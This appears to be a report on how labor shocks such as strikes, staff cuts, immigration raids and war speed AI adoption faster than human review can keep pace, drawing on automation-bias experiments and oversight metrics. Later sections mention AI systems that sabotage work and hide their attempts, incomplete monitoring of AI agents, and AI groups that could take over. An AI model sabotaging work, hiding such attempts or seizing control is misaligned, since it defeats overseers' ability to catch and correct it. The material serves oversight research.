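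Journalists have had some success enforcing the AI clauses in their contracts. In December 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico had broken its union contract by launching two AI products without notifying and consulting the union, according to Poynter (2026). At ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, about 150 staff struck for 24 hours in April 2026 over pay, layoffs and AI. Their demands included the right to refuse a tool if they believed in good faith that it would introduce errors. Management replied that it was too soon to know how AI would affect the work and that it didn't want to make promises it couldn't keep. CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) describes the strike as the first at a major news organization to address AI use.

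The right to refuse a tool is partly a safety measure, because it lets the person who sees an error stop it. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026) reports that nurses at the city's Allegheny General Hospital also won limits on AI in a new contract. None of the journalists' unions interviewed for the Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall* knew of a member whom AI had replaced. In journalism, at least, most of the bargaining concerns something that unions fear but their members have not experienced.

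### May an employer automate a striker's job?

American law lets employers permanently replace some strikers with other people, but no court has directly decided whether they may do the same with software. The answer depends first on the reason for the strike. If workers strike because their employer broke labor law, the employer may not permanently replace them. If they strike over pay or conditions, they are *economic strikers* and have less protection.

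The rule on economic strikers comes from *NLRB v. Mackay Radio & Telegraph Co.* (1938). The company had kept its San Francisco office running during a strike by bringing in operators from other cities, some of whom wanted to stay. The Supreme Court held that an employer may keep replacements in order to "protect and continue his business". But it may not discriminate when deciding which strikers to take back, for example by refusing the most active union members.

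In *NLRB v. Fleetwood Trailer Co.* (1967), a manufacturer had cut production and had no work for six strikers when they asked to return. It later hired six new people instead. The Court held that an employer who refuses to take strikers back must show "legitimate and substantial business justifications". It mentioned, without deciding the point, that one justification might be that the employer had eliminated a job for genuine reasons such as improving efficiency. That remark doesn't bind later courts, but it is the closest the Supreme Court has come to addressing automation.

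Gantt, a Harvard law student, reviews later lower-court rulings. Two federal appeals courts accepted that a striker's job may disappear for economic reasons. A third ruled against an employer that had secretly hired permanent replacements, because the secrecy suggested that the employer wanted to break the union.

Gantt proposes that labor authorities should presume that automating an economic striker's job is unlawful, since starting to automate only after a strike has begun looks like retaliation. The employer could overcome the presumption by showing, for example, that it had already automated much of the work before the strike, or that the technology improved during the strike and became cheaper than hiring people.

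The hardest case is an employer who argues that the strike itself proved that people cost more than machines. Under the holdup argument, the risk of a stoppage is a real cost, but the right to strike protects workers' ability to impose that cost. If the argument always succeeded, any effective strike would justify automating the strikers' jobs. Gantt would require the employer to show exactly how the strike raised costs and why automation is now cheaper, which a careful employer could sometimes do.

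As a side effect, the presumption would put an employer with an automation plan from before the strike in a stronger position than one who improvised, giving employers a reason to plan early. This could weaken unions, but it might also make the handover safer, because an early plan leaves time to test the system.

The proposal might not help Montefiore's nurses. The hospital reinstated them and eliminated their jobs months later, so their case rests on their contract, not on whether the hospital could refuse to reinstate strikers. An employer could avoid the presumption with a similar delay.

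The Committee on Freedom of Association of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, has developed principles on strikes for over 70 years. It accepts the replacement of strikers only in essential services where the law forbids strikes, or where a strike would cause an acute national crisis. Vogt and Subasinghe argue that the same limits should apply to replacing strikers with AI, because their purpose is to stop employers from carrying on as if there were no strike. They also argue that permanent automation in retaliation for a strike amounts to dismissing people for striking, which ILO Convention 98 forbids. No ILO body has ruled on AI used in this way.

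Their argument from purpose is stronger than their argument that AI counts as a replacement worker because people build and operate it. People also build and operate every other machine, including automatic telephone exchanges. The principle would also need a limit, because nearly every office already runs on software and nobody expects an employer to switch it all off during a strike. A rule against introducing new systems, or against giving existing ones the strikers' tasks, would be easier to apply.

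A ruling would have limited force in the United States, which has not ratified Convention 98. The committee criticized the permanent replacement of strikers there in 1991, but the Mackay rule, which allows it, still stands.

Both proposals concern retaliation, and they apply regardless of whether the software works or anyone checks it. An employer that isn't retaliating could lawfully give strikers' work to an untested system, unless another law forbids it.

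### Shortages of workers, real and claimed

Companies also point to a lack of workers when they promote AI. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in March 2026, the engineering company Siemens cited more than 400,000 open manufacturing jobs and argued that industrial AI could help. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) compares this with official figures for February, when 7.6 million Americans, or 4.4 percent of the labor force, were unemployed and employers outside farming cut 92,000 jobs.

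Rohde accepts that a factory can be short of skilled workers while other people can't find jobs, but worries that companies use a shortage in one trade to justify replacing people in others. This may lead to what Rohde calls *capability masking*, in which AI produces plausible work, managers conclude that it has replaced the skill behind the work, and they stop hiring and training people. The damage appears later, when something unusual goes wrong and few people understand the system. Rohde's paper synthesizes other research and does not measure how often this happens.

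#### Farms after the immigration raids

The closest recent parallel to the end of the bracero program is on American farms. Many farm workers lack legal status, and in 2025 the Trump administration greatly expanded immigration raids and deportations. That July Brooke Rollins, the agriculture secretary, promised no amnesty and said automation was part of the long-term answer to farmers' need for labor.

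The government then made it easier to hire other people. In October 2025 the Department of Labor lowered the cost of employing H-2A workers, whom farmers bring in legally for seasonal jobs, by changing how it calculates their minimum pay. The department justified the change partly by citing the threat that labor shortages posed to food production. Unlike Congress's decision to let the bracero program end, this rule gave growers a cheaper substitute. The H-2A program also has no overall cap on workers.

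The raids were also unpredictable. In June 2025 immigration officials told agents to pause most raids on farms, then reversed the order within days. Growers can't easily tell whether the shortage will last long enough to justify buying a machine that lasts ten years. According to the theory of waiting, that uncertainty is a reason to put off the purchase.

Growers of many crops still have few machines to buy. Laser weeders are available and began spreading before the raids, but robots that pick soft fruit have struggled. Abundant Robotics, which made an apple-picking robot, closed in 2021, well before the recent enforcement, even though growers had complained for years about a lack of pickers.

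The claim that enforcement has sped up farm automation has therefore not been shown to be true, and there are good reasons to doubt the effect was large in the first year. Researchers could test it as Clemens and colleagues did for the braceros, by comparing crops and counties that relied heavily on unauthorized workers with those that didn't. The next federal census of agriculture covers 2027, so a full count will take some time.

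#### The tax agency and Social Security

The US government also created shortages in its own offices. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, had about 103,000 employees in January 2025. By May it had lost about a quarter of them, according to a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. The same office had earlier reported that 31 percent of revenue agents, who carry out audits, had left or were leaving by March.

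Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told Congress that May that better technology and the AI boom would help keep tax collections up. In November the software company Salesforce confirmed that several IRS divisions would use its AI agents, including the office that hears taxpayers' appeals. A Salesforce executive said the agents were not allowed to make final decisions or pay out money.

The IRS was already adopting automation and AI before the staff cuts. It introduced automated phone assistants in 2022 and began using AI to choose large partnerships to audit in 2023, when it had extra money from Congress and was hiring. In 2025, officials said one reason they were comfortable with a smaller staff was that they expected AI to help. The shortage may have led to more use of AI, or faith in AI may have made the shortage seem acceptable. The inspectors' head counts are not enough to tell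 which happened, and the claim that the cuts sped up the use of AI has not been demonstrated.

In November 2024, the inspector general published a report urging the IRS, which had fallen behind on its rules for AI, to speed up its efforts to govern the technology. The agency then lost a quarter of its staff in the cuts.

The evidence is somewhat better for the Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits to more than 70 million people. In February 2025 it announced that it would cut its staff from about 57,000 to 50,000. That year it put an AI system on its national phone line to answer callers' questions. Former officials told KFF Health News in August 2025 that the agency had tested the system under the previous administration and shelved it.

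If they are right, a lack of readiness caused the delay and new management ended it. But the agency's new commissioner, Frank Bisignano, came from a financial technology company and wanted more automation anyway, so the staff cuts and the phone system may both have come from the same outlook. The SSA also didn't rely on software alone, as it moved about 1,000 people from its local offices to the phones. The handover to machines probably sped up, but the shortage may not have been the cause.

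At the end of 2025 the agency's inspector general reviewed its published phone figures, including how long callers waited, and found them accurate. Speed is easier to measure than whether callers get the right answer. A caller who quickly gets a wrong answer about a benefit may not find out until a payment fails to arrive, and the average waiting time would not reflect the mistake.

### A flood of software flaws

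In 2026 AI created an emergency for the people who repair software. Researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and the security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). Attackers still exploit about 1.4 percent of flaws, so the number of exploited flaws to defend against has also roughly doubled. In October alone Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws, more than in any earlier full year, Krebs on Security reported that month.

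This counts as a shock here because it makes skilled labor scarce. The number of people who can judge a fix didn't double. One obvious response would be to let AI write the fixes and have people check them less carefully, or not at all.

AI could already write security fixes before the surge. In August 2025, in the final of the US government's AI Cyber Challenge, the competing systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in real software and fixed 43 of them without human help. That October, Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, an AI agent that had already contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. DeepMind's researchers reviewed every fix before submitting it.

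There is little sign that software maintainers stopped reviewing AI-written fixes in 2026. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its AI has found. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reported a count by VulnCheck of 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, which means only about 4 percent had been fixed. If maintainers had been accepting AI-written fixes unread, the backlog should have been much smaller. The delay leaves known security holes open, but part of it is the time that careful review takes.

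The most alarming episode came in October and involved two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of websites. Researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. Word leaked before the fixes were ready, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the defenders. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

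The site owners reduced the danger by cutting back their service until they could deal with it safely, much as the Federal Aviation Administration did in 1981. By October 26 attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass attacks. Owners who installed the fixes within hours had little time to test them on their own sites. AI's documented role was in finding the flaws.

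So the evidence shows that flaws are being found faster, but it is doubtful so far that the emergency made defenders let AI repair software with less review. Less review would be dangerous. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a routine update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The update supplied 21 pieces of data to a program that expected 20. A bug in the company's automatic check let the update through, and it went to customers everywhere at once because such updates are meant to be fast. Afterwards CrowdStrike began releasing them in stages. No AI wrote that update, but an AI-written fix released the same way could fail just as widely.

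### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the clearest case of a shock that pushed machines toward more autonomy. Ukrainian pilots steer small explosive drones using video from an onboard camera. Russian forces jam the radio link, and the signal also weakens as the drone drops low near its target, so the pilot often loses control in the last few hundred meters.

With *terminal guidance*, the pilot picks a target on the screen, the software locks on to its image, and the drone flies the last stretch by itself, even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent and cut the number needed for each target from eight or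 nine to one or two. The figures are consistent, since a pilot needs about eight drones per hit on average at a hit rate of 12 percent and fewer than two at 75 percent. However, they come largely from people involved in making or using the drones, and drones with and without autonomous navigation probably faced different weather, targets and jamming.

Crews are also scarce. Training a good pilot takes weeks, and new pilots miss far more often than experienced ones. Software that handles the hardest part of the flight lets an inexperienced pilot do more.

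Still, both armies had a way around jamming that didn't require autonomy. From 2024 they also used drones that unroll a thin optical fiber behind them as they fly. Nobody can jam the fiber, and the pilot keeps a clear picture and full control until the drone strikes, though the cable adds weight and can snag or break. Because every drone still needs a pilot, the fiber doesn't ease the shortage of crews. That shortage is therefore the stronger reason to let software take over the rest of the flight.

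The war influenced the direction of development, because engineers built terminal guidance to overcome jamming and units used it for that reason. The size of this effect is harder to judge. According to Bondar, AI-guided drones made up well under 1 percent of the nearly two million that Ukraine acquired in 2024. In 2025 the company Auterion agreed to supply 33,000 guidance kits, a large increase but still a small share. Cheap image-recognition chips would also have reached armies without this war, though probably more slowly.

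Bondar found that people still chose the targets and that full autonomy was not in use on the battlefield. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, the pilot had control until lock-on. After that, if the link failed, nobody could call the drone off, even if the soldiers in view were surrendering or the vehicle turned out to be an ambulance. With terminal guidance, this period lasts only seconds. The pilot would lose the decision much earlier with a drone that searched for its own targets.

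Soldiers had strong reasons to use the software before anyone had tested it thoroughly, since the alternative was often a wasted drone or a crew exposed to fire. The same jamming also makes mistakes hard to find afterwards, because the video stops when the link fails and any recording on board is destroyed when the drone explodes.

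## Experiments: how well people check machines under time pressure

None of the recent cases shows how well people checked the software's work. Experimenters can measure this because they know which of a machine's answers are wrong and can count how many of those errors people catch.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. It can lead to a *commission error*, in which someone follows wrong advice, as when a doctor adopts the software's incorrect diagnosis, or an *omission error*, in which someone misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the older research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that people monitor automation less closely when other tasks compete for their attention. Experts did this as well as beginners, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation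 bias.

### Fewer reviewers and more to review

Suppose V outputs need review each week, each takes L hours to review properly, and the reviewers have C hours in total. They can review everything properly only if V × L is no greater than C. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) uses this condition to show what happens when output grows beyond what reviewers can check.

In an invented example, reviewers have 50 hours a week, enough to check 100 outputs at half an hour each. One output in ten contains an error, and the reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors, so they find eight a week and miss two. A strike then removes half the reviewers while new software doubles the output. The remaining reviewers have time to check only a quarter of the 200 outputs. If they still catch 80 percent of the errors in those, they find four of the 20 errors and miss 16. The organization now knows about half as many errors,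 while eight times as many get through.

Some cutting back is sensible. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), each minute of review removes a constant fraction κ of the remaining risk, so the first minutes catch the most. If an output starts with risk π, an escaped error costs K, and each minute of review costs θ because other work has to wait, the best review time is

t = (1/κ) × ln(κKπ/θ).

With π at 10 percent, κ at 0.2, K at 1,000 and θ at 1, the reviewer should spend 15 minutes and accept a remaining risk of 0.5 percent. If a growing queue raises θ to 4, the best review time falls to eight minutes and the remaining risk rises to 2 percent. A hurried reviewer may therefore be right to check less, provided they know the risk and spend their time where it matters.

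### Following bad advice

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) ran the clearest test, in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. They gave 316 people 20 minutes of logic puzzles about choosing medicines for sick aliens. The best medicine scored 1, a less effective one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. One group had no AI, one saw its advice along with each puzzle, one had to answer before seeing the advice and could then change their answers, and a fourth got a mixture. Half of the participants saw a countdown for the session and another that recommended a minute per puzzle.

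The AI recommended the best medicine about 60 percent of the time. The last column shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI when it recommended something else.

| | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no timers | 0.66 | 86 | |
| No AI, timers | 0.51 | 44 | |
| Advice first, no timers | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Advice first, timers | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
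| Own answer first, no timers | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Own answer first, timers | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Time pressure made people who saw the advice first much more likely to follow it when it was bad. Yet their scores hardly fell, while the scores of people without AI fell a lot. The AI alone would have scored 0.70, so a rushed person did better by relying on it than by working alone. Had the AI been worse than a rushed person working alone, relying on it would have lowered scores.

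Pathologists reacted less strongly to time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. These estimates matter because a common genetic test needs at least 25 percent tumor cells to be reliable. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. Both times, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

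With the AI's help, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or 7 percent, an expert who had been on the correct side of the 25 percent line moved to the wrong side along with the AI. This happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. (The 560 include all the cases in which the AI was right, so people must have followed wrong advice more than 7 percent of the time when they got it.)

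Those mistakes were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 points compared with 19.4. With only 19 cases in each condition and errors that varied widely, the difference could easily be chance. There is stronger evidence that hurried experts gave the AI's number more weight. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), experts averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it.

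Other studies differ on whether time pressure makes people rely more on machines. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* found greater reliance when people looked for targets in a simulated drone mission, and *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports the same for a job like passport control. But Rosbach and colleagues cite luggage-screening experiments by Rieger and Manzey (2020) as evidence that people can rely less on a machine when time is short.

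Whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's advice may explain part of this. Swaroop and colleagues describe research by Cao and colleagues in which people answered before seeing the advice. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the advice less. Perhaps a hurried person tends to stay with whichever answer came first, the machine's or their own, which psychologists call *anchoring*.

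### Missing what is wrong

Time pressure also increases omission errors. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, people searching X-ray images were right 90.4 percent of the time under low time pressure and 83.7 percent under high pressure. Accuracy fell by 9.4 percentage points on bags that contained a target and by 4.0 points on bags that didn't, so most of the additional errors were missed targets. People were right slightly less often with an automated aid than without one.

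Even people who aren't in a hurry miss many errors in work that looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people complete short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a flaw that the automatic tests didn't catch. Participants fixed the flaw in 28 of 71 cases, even though the instructions had warned them that the tests covered only basic functions.

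Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the flaw and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went into repairing the code, so the difference doesn't prove that working more slowly helps people find flaws. But a reviewer with six minutes per task can't find and repair a flaw when that took these participants about eleven.

Participants rarely knew they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Employers therefore can't tell whether staff are checking well enough by asking how sure they feel. Counting keystrokes would be no better, because people who caught the flaw spent more of the task not typing (62 percent, compared with 43 percent for those who missed it), probably because they were reading.

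Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the hidden flaws and beginners 17 percent, though the groups had only seven and six people. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who didn't.

Medical studies show a similar pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller study of nine readers, in which false alarms from the AI strongly swayed inexperienced readers but did not sway very experienced ones.

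The readers in Dratsch's experiment worked without time pressure, so the type of shock matters as well as its size. A strike or early retirements that remove senior staff could increase automation bias even if the remaining staff have plenty of time.

### Remedies and what they cost

Asking people for their own answer first is the best-known remedy. In Swaroop's experiment, hurried people who answered first followed bad advice 44 percent of the time instead of 59 percent, but took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. At those rates, someone who sees the advice first gets through about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and follows bad advice on about seven, while someone who answers first gets through about 22 and follows bad advice on about four. In a hospital, getting through seven fewer cases would leave seven more patients waiting.

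Having people answer before they see the AI's suggestion takes less time overall if only some of them have to do it. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who followed the AI too readily in the first half of a session mostly did so in the second half too. Answering first raised these people's scores on hard puzzles from 55 to 70 percent, but it mainly slowed everyone else down.

This remedy can backfire when the deadline is very short. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) had 393 people read seven documents about a polluted water supply and write an essay on whether a city should accept the polluter's offer. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes and got access to a chatbot at different times. The table shows their average essay scores.

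| Chatbot access | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had to work alone before getting the chatbot did worst, clearly worse than those who had it from the start. With 30 minutes the order reversed, although the gaps between individual groups were too small to be certain of. The chatbot gave accurate answers in the researchers' tests, so the experiment provides little evidence on how well people catch errors. But with 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout remembered fewer of the documents and were worse at judging which sources to trust than those without it. People who know the material less well are less likely to notice a machine's mistakes.

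Asking people to judge before they see the AI's advice doesn't always help. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested several ways of delaying the advice and found no significant improvement in overall accuracy. People who could ask for advice followed it more often, whether it was right or wrong, than those who saw it automatically, probably because they asked when they were unsure.

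Reviewers short of time can also check part of every document. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI model reviewing financial briefs drafted by another AI. The reviewer caught 32 percent of the flawed drafts when it could look up one figure in each, 48 percent with three lookups and all of them with nine. At these rates, a team with time for an average of one lookup per draft would catch about 32 percent of the flawed drafts by checking one figure in each, but only 11 percent by fully checking one draft in nine. The experiment did not test people, who may lose time each time they start on a new document. When the AI reviewer could choose how much to check, it almost always checked everything or nothing.

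Seeing the machine fail makes people more careful, but not for long. In the programming study, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden flaws when the previous task had contained an obvious failure. When one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. These results come from only 12 and six people, respectively. If they hold up, an employer who planted errors to keep staff alert would have to do so often, and finding each one would take time that staff are already short of.

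Organizations can also avoid the delay of checking by showing the work to fewer people. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a five-week workplace trial in 2024 in which reviews took 5.5 percent longer when reviewers could see AI-written fixes for their comments. The reviewers felt responsible for checking the fixes. The team then collapsed the fixes on the reviewers' screens, and the delay disappeared. The programmer who wrote the code still saw each fix, but one fewer person was likely to read it.

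### From minutes in a laboratory to months of short staffing

According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. The time pressure is also artificial. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually hurry because they have too many cases, not because of a countdown. They can spend longer on a difficult case and less on the next, which a countdown doesn't allow.

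The machines in these experiments are also wrong unusually often. The AI in the alien puzzles gave bad advice about 40 percent of the time, and 12 of the last 40 suggestions in the mammogram study were wrong. Trusted real-world systems fail less often, which gives users less reason to stay alert, so these experiments may understate how many errors people miss. But a doctor with a real patient has a stronger reason to look carefully than a volunteer solving alien puzzles.

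Habits formed under time pressure may outlast it. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off every five minutes. People who had worked with the timers kept working fast once they were off, which is why the experiment found no clear effect of time pressure on whether people followed bad advice. The experiment tested this only over minutes, but if these habits also last for months, hiring more staff after a shock won't by itself restore careful checking.

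Evidence from real workplaces is more reassuring, though these workplaces introduced their systems in an orderly way. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases for specialists, found no sign in the doctors' notes that they were simply copying its assessments. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists averaged 39 seconds on scans that the AI had marked normal and 67 seconds on the others. That seems a sensible use of their time, because the researchers calculated that even if nobody had read the scans marked normal, AI-supported screening would still have found 16.7 percent more cancers than screening without it.

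Some workplace trials last for months. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* includes two trials of software that writes up medical visits, one with 238 doctors over 12 weeks and one with 66 clinicians over 24 weeks. The software reduced workload in the first trial and exhaustion in the second, so AI that takes over paperwork may give people more time for checking. But the trials mainly measured how clinicians felt, not whether they still caught the software's mistakes by the end.

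## Could a shock push AI use ahead of oversight?

Laboratory studies measure how many errors people miss when they are hurried. An organization's oversight of its machines after a shock also depends on how much work needs checking, how much harm that work could do, and who is left to judge it.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide the oversight gap into parts that can change separately. *Oversight demand* is the amount of oversight the work needs. *Oversight capacity* is an organization's ability to provide it, including expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. The oversight people achieve can fall short of capacity if, for example, a firm with enough reviewers skips reviews to save money. Chan and colleagues were writing about AI companies that use AI for their own research, but the terms apply equally well to a hospital or a tax office.

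### What widens the gap

AI increases the need for oversight if it makes more errors than the people it replaces, produces more work each day, or makes decisions with larger consequences. Oversight weakens if an employer cuts staff, if the remaining staff lose their detailed knowledge of the work because they no longer do it, or if the pace makes them careless. AI can also produce results that are harder for people to understand.

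AI can also make oversight easier. It may make fewer errors than people, and it leaves logs that people can review later. Employers can monitor software continuously, which staff would not tolerate being subjected to. AI can also give people more time for checking, though Chan and colleagues note that they may use it to produce more instead.

Suppose reviewers can check 100 outputs a day and 120 arrive. Then half the reviewers leave, and AI raises the number of outputs to 400 a day.

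| | Checks a day | Outputs a day | Share checked | Unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 120 | 83% | 20 |
| Only the staff cut | 50 | 120 | 42% | 70 |
| Only the rise in output | 100 | 400 | 25% | 300 |
| Both | 50 | 400 | 12.5% | 350 |

Checking 83 percent of the 400 outputs would take 333 checks a day, almost seven times what the remaining staff can do. The office could instead accept only 60 outputs a day, but a manager who has just brought in AI to keep up with the work is unlikely to choose that.

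Some outputs need little or no checking, so the share checked doesn't measure the oversight gap. If only 40 of the 400 could do serious harm and the staff can tell which, they can check all 40 and have time for ten more. If they can't tell, 50 random checks will include about five of the 40. Sorting the outputs by risk therefore helps a lot, but someone has to work out how before the rush starts.

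The number of checks also doesn't reflect their quality. Gaube and colleagues stress that overseers need skill and authority, so if the more experienced half of the staff left, the office has lost more than half its capacity for oversight.

### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a similar case at a real software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before accepting. The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

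By the end, output per developer and the load on each reviewer had both almost doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People also increasingly approved changes without comment.

The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it covers only problems that someone noticed during the study, and a security hole can stay hidden for years. The study also did not include a sudden loss of half the reviewers, as might happen in a strike or a round of dismissals.

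Human review is rarer still for changes that AI agents submit themselves. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 such changes and found no recorded review for 61 percent of them. AI agents alone reviewed another 23 percent, and people visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16 percent. Someone may have read a change without leaving a record, so these figures probably understate human checking. They also don't show how many of the unreviewed changes mattered.

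### Measures and thresholds

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and the effects of that automation. The seven below relate most directly to oversight, and most of them would work outside AI companies.

| Measure | What it helps to estimate | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How often safeguards catch an AI system told to sabotage work in a test | Capacity | The test may not resemble real work |
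| Surveys of AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Demand and oversight achieved | Staff may play down AI's role |
| Time staff spend checking AI's work | Oversight achieved | Time spent doesn't show quality |
| Defects in AI's work, sorted by the kind of review it had | The gap itself | People may never find some defects |
| Real incidents in which AI tried to subvert the work | Demand | AI may hide its attempts |
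| Number and seniority of staff | Capacity | Staff numbers change for many reasons |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | Demand | Practice may differ from the list |

The defect count comes closest to measuring the gap, but Chan and colleagues expect it to take the most effort, and it arrives late. In the first week of a strike, an employer can't know how many of that week's errors will surface in the spring, but it knows how many people are at work and what it has just allowed the software to do. Those two crude measures may be the only ones available in time.

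Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, make the related criticism that many of the proposed measures lag behind events, and that nobody has said what level of any of them should stop the work. They propose that independent auditors pick a piece of work and ask the team responsible to explain it without AI's help, rather like a thesis defense. The team would have to understand the work's design, how it behaves and how they made it, though no single person would have to know everything. A team that failed would have to stop that work, and any release that depends on it, until it could pass. A team that kept failing would lose its permission to release anything.

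Some evidence suggests this would change behavior. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Mosier and others (1996) in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked the machine more and showed less automation bias. Nobody has yet shown that the audits themselves work. After a shock, the people who could have passed an audit may have left, so the audit could stop work when the employer most wants it to continue. If managers can waive the rule in an emergency, they will probably do so in the first one.

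### Why the old brakes are weaker

Earlier machines such as the tomato harvester took years to build and install. An employer can switch on an AI system within days, sometimes because it is already part of software the staff use. This gives inspectors less time to catch up.

AI is also easier than older machines to move from one job to another. An automatic elevator does one job, but a chatbot that a hospital bought to draft letters can also summarize patients' charts, and a manager with half the staff missing may ask it to. Because the hospital buys nothing new, no purchase prompts a review of whether the chatbot is ready for the new job.

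Many employers also depend on the same few AI suppliers. If an epidemic leads a thousand offices to start using one supplier's AI in the same week, they may all make the same mistake.

At AI companies, slow adoption of new tools has already stopped limiting AI use, even without a labor shock. Bodkin and colleagues cite company reports that AI writes at least three quarters of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An outside review in 2026 found that monitoring of AI agents inside OpenAI was incomplete, and the company then expanded it, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

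### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

A much larger handover could happen if a government or an AI company gave AI a central part in running its affairs. Kokotajlo (2026), who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, posted a draft in March called *Types of Handoff to AIs*. It separates two things this might involve.

In a *trust handoff*, people put AI systems in a position to do them serious harm and rely on the systems not to. In a *decision handoff*, the AI makes the decisions in practice, even if a person still signs them. Kokotajlo compares a decision handoff to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king has the formal authority, but the vizier's views are a better guide to whether the kingdom will invade its neighbor.

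People can hand over both trust and decisions to AI on a small scale. A programmer who lets AI write most of a program hands over some trust, because the AI could have inserted a security flaw unnoticed. One who accepts nearly every suggestion without reading it also hands over decisions. At the largest scale, handing over trust means that a group of AI systems could plausibly take over the world if it tried.

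Trusting AI with power and letting it make decisions call for different evidence. A nonprofit's board might be sure that a candidate for chief executive would never lie to it or resist dismissal, and still not want to hire someone whose goals differ from its own. Likewise, an AI system that can safely hold power may still make poor decisions. In principle, people could also let AI make decisions without trusting it, if other systems and human monitors watched closely enough to stop a takeover, though Kokotajlo finds this hard to imagine.

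Why would anyone hand over trust before they had good evidence? Kokotajlo's answer is that the alternatives may look worse, for instance in an arms race on the brink of a world war. Suppose a government puts the risk of catastrophe at 2 percent if it keeps control of its strategy and at 10 percent if it gives control to AI. It keeps control. Then a crisis raises the first figure to 20 percent. Handing over now looks better, although the AI is exactly as risky as before. (The percentages are invented.)

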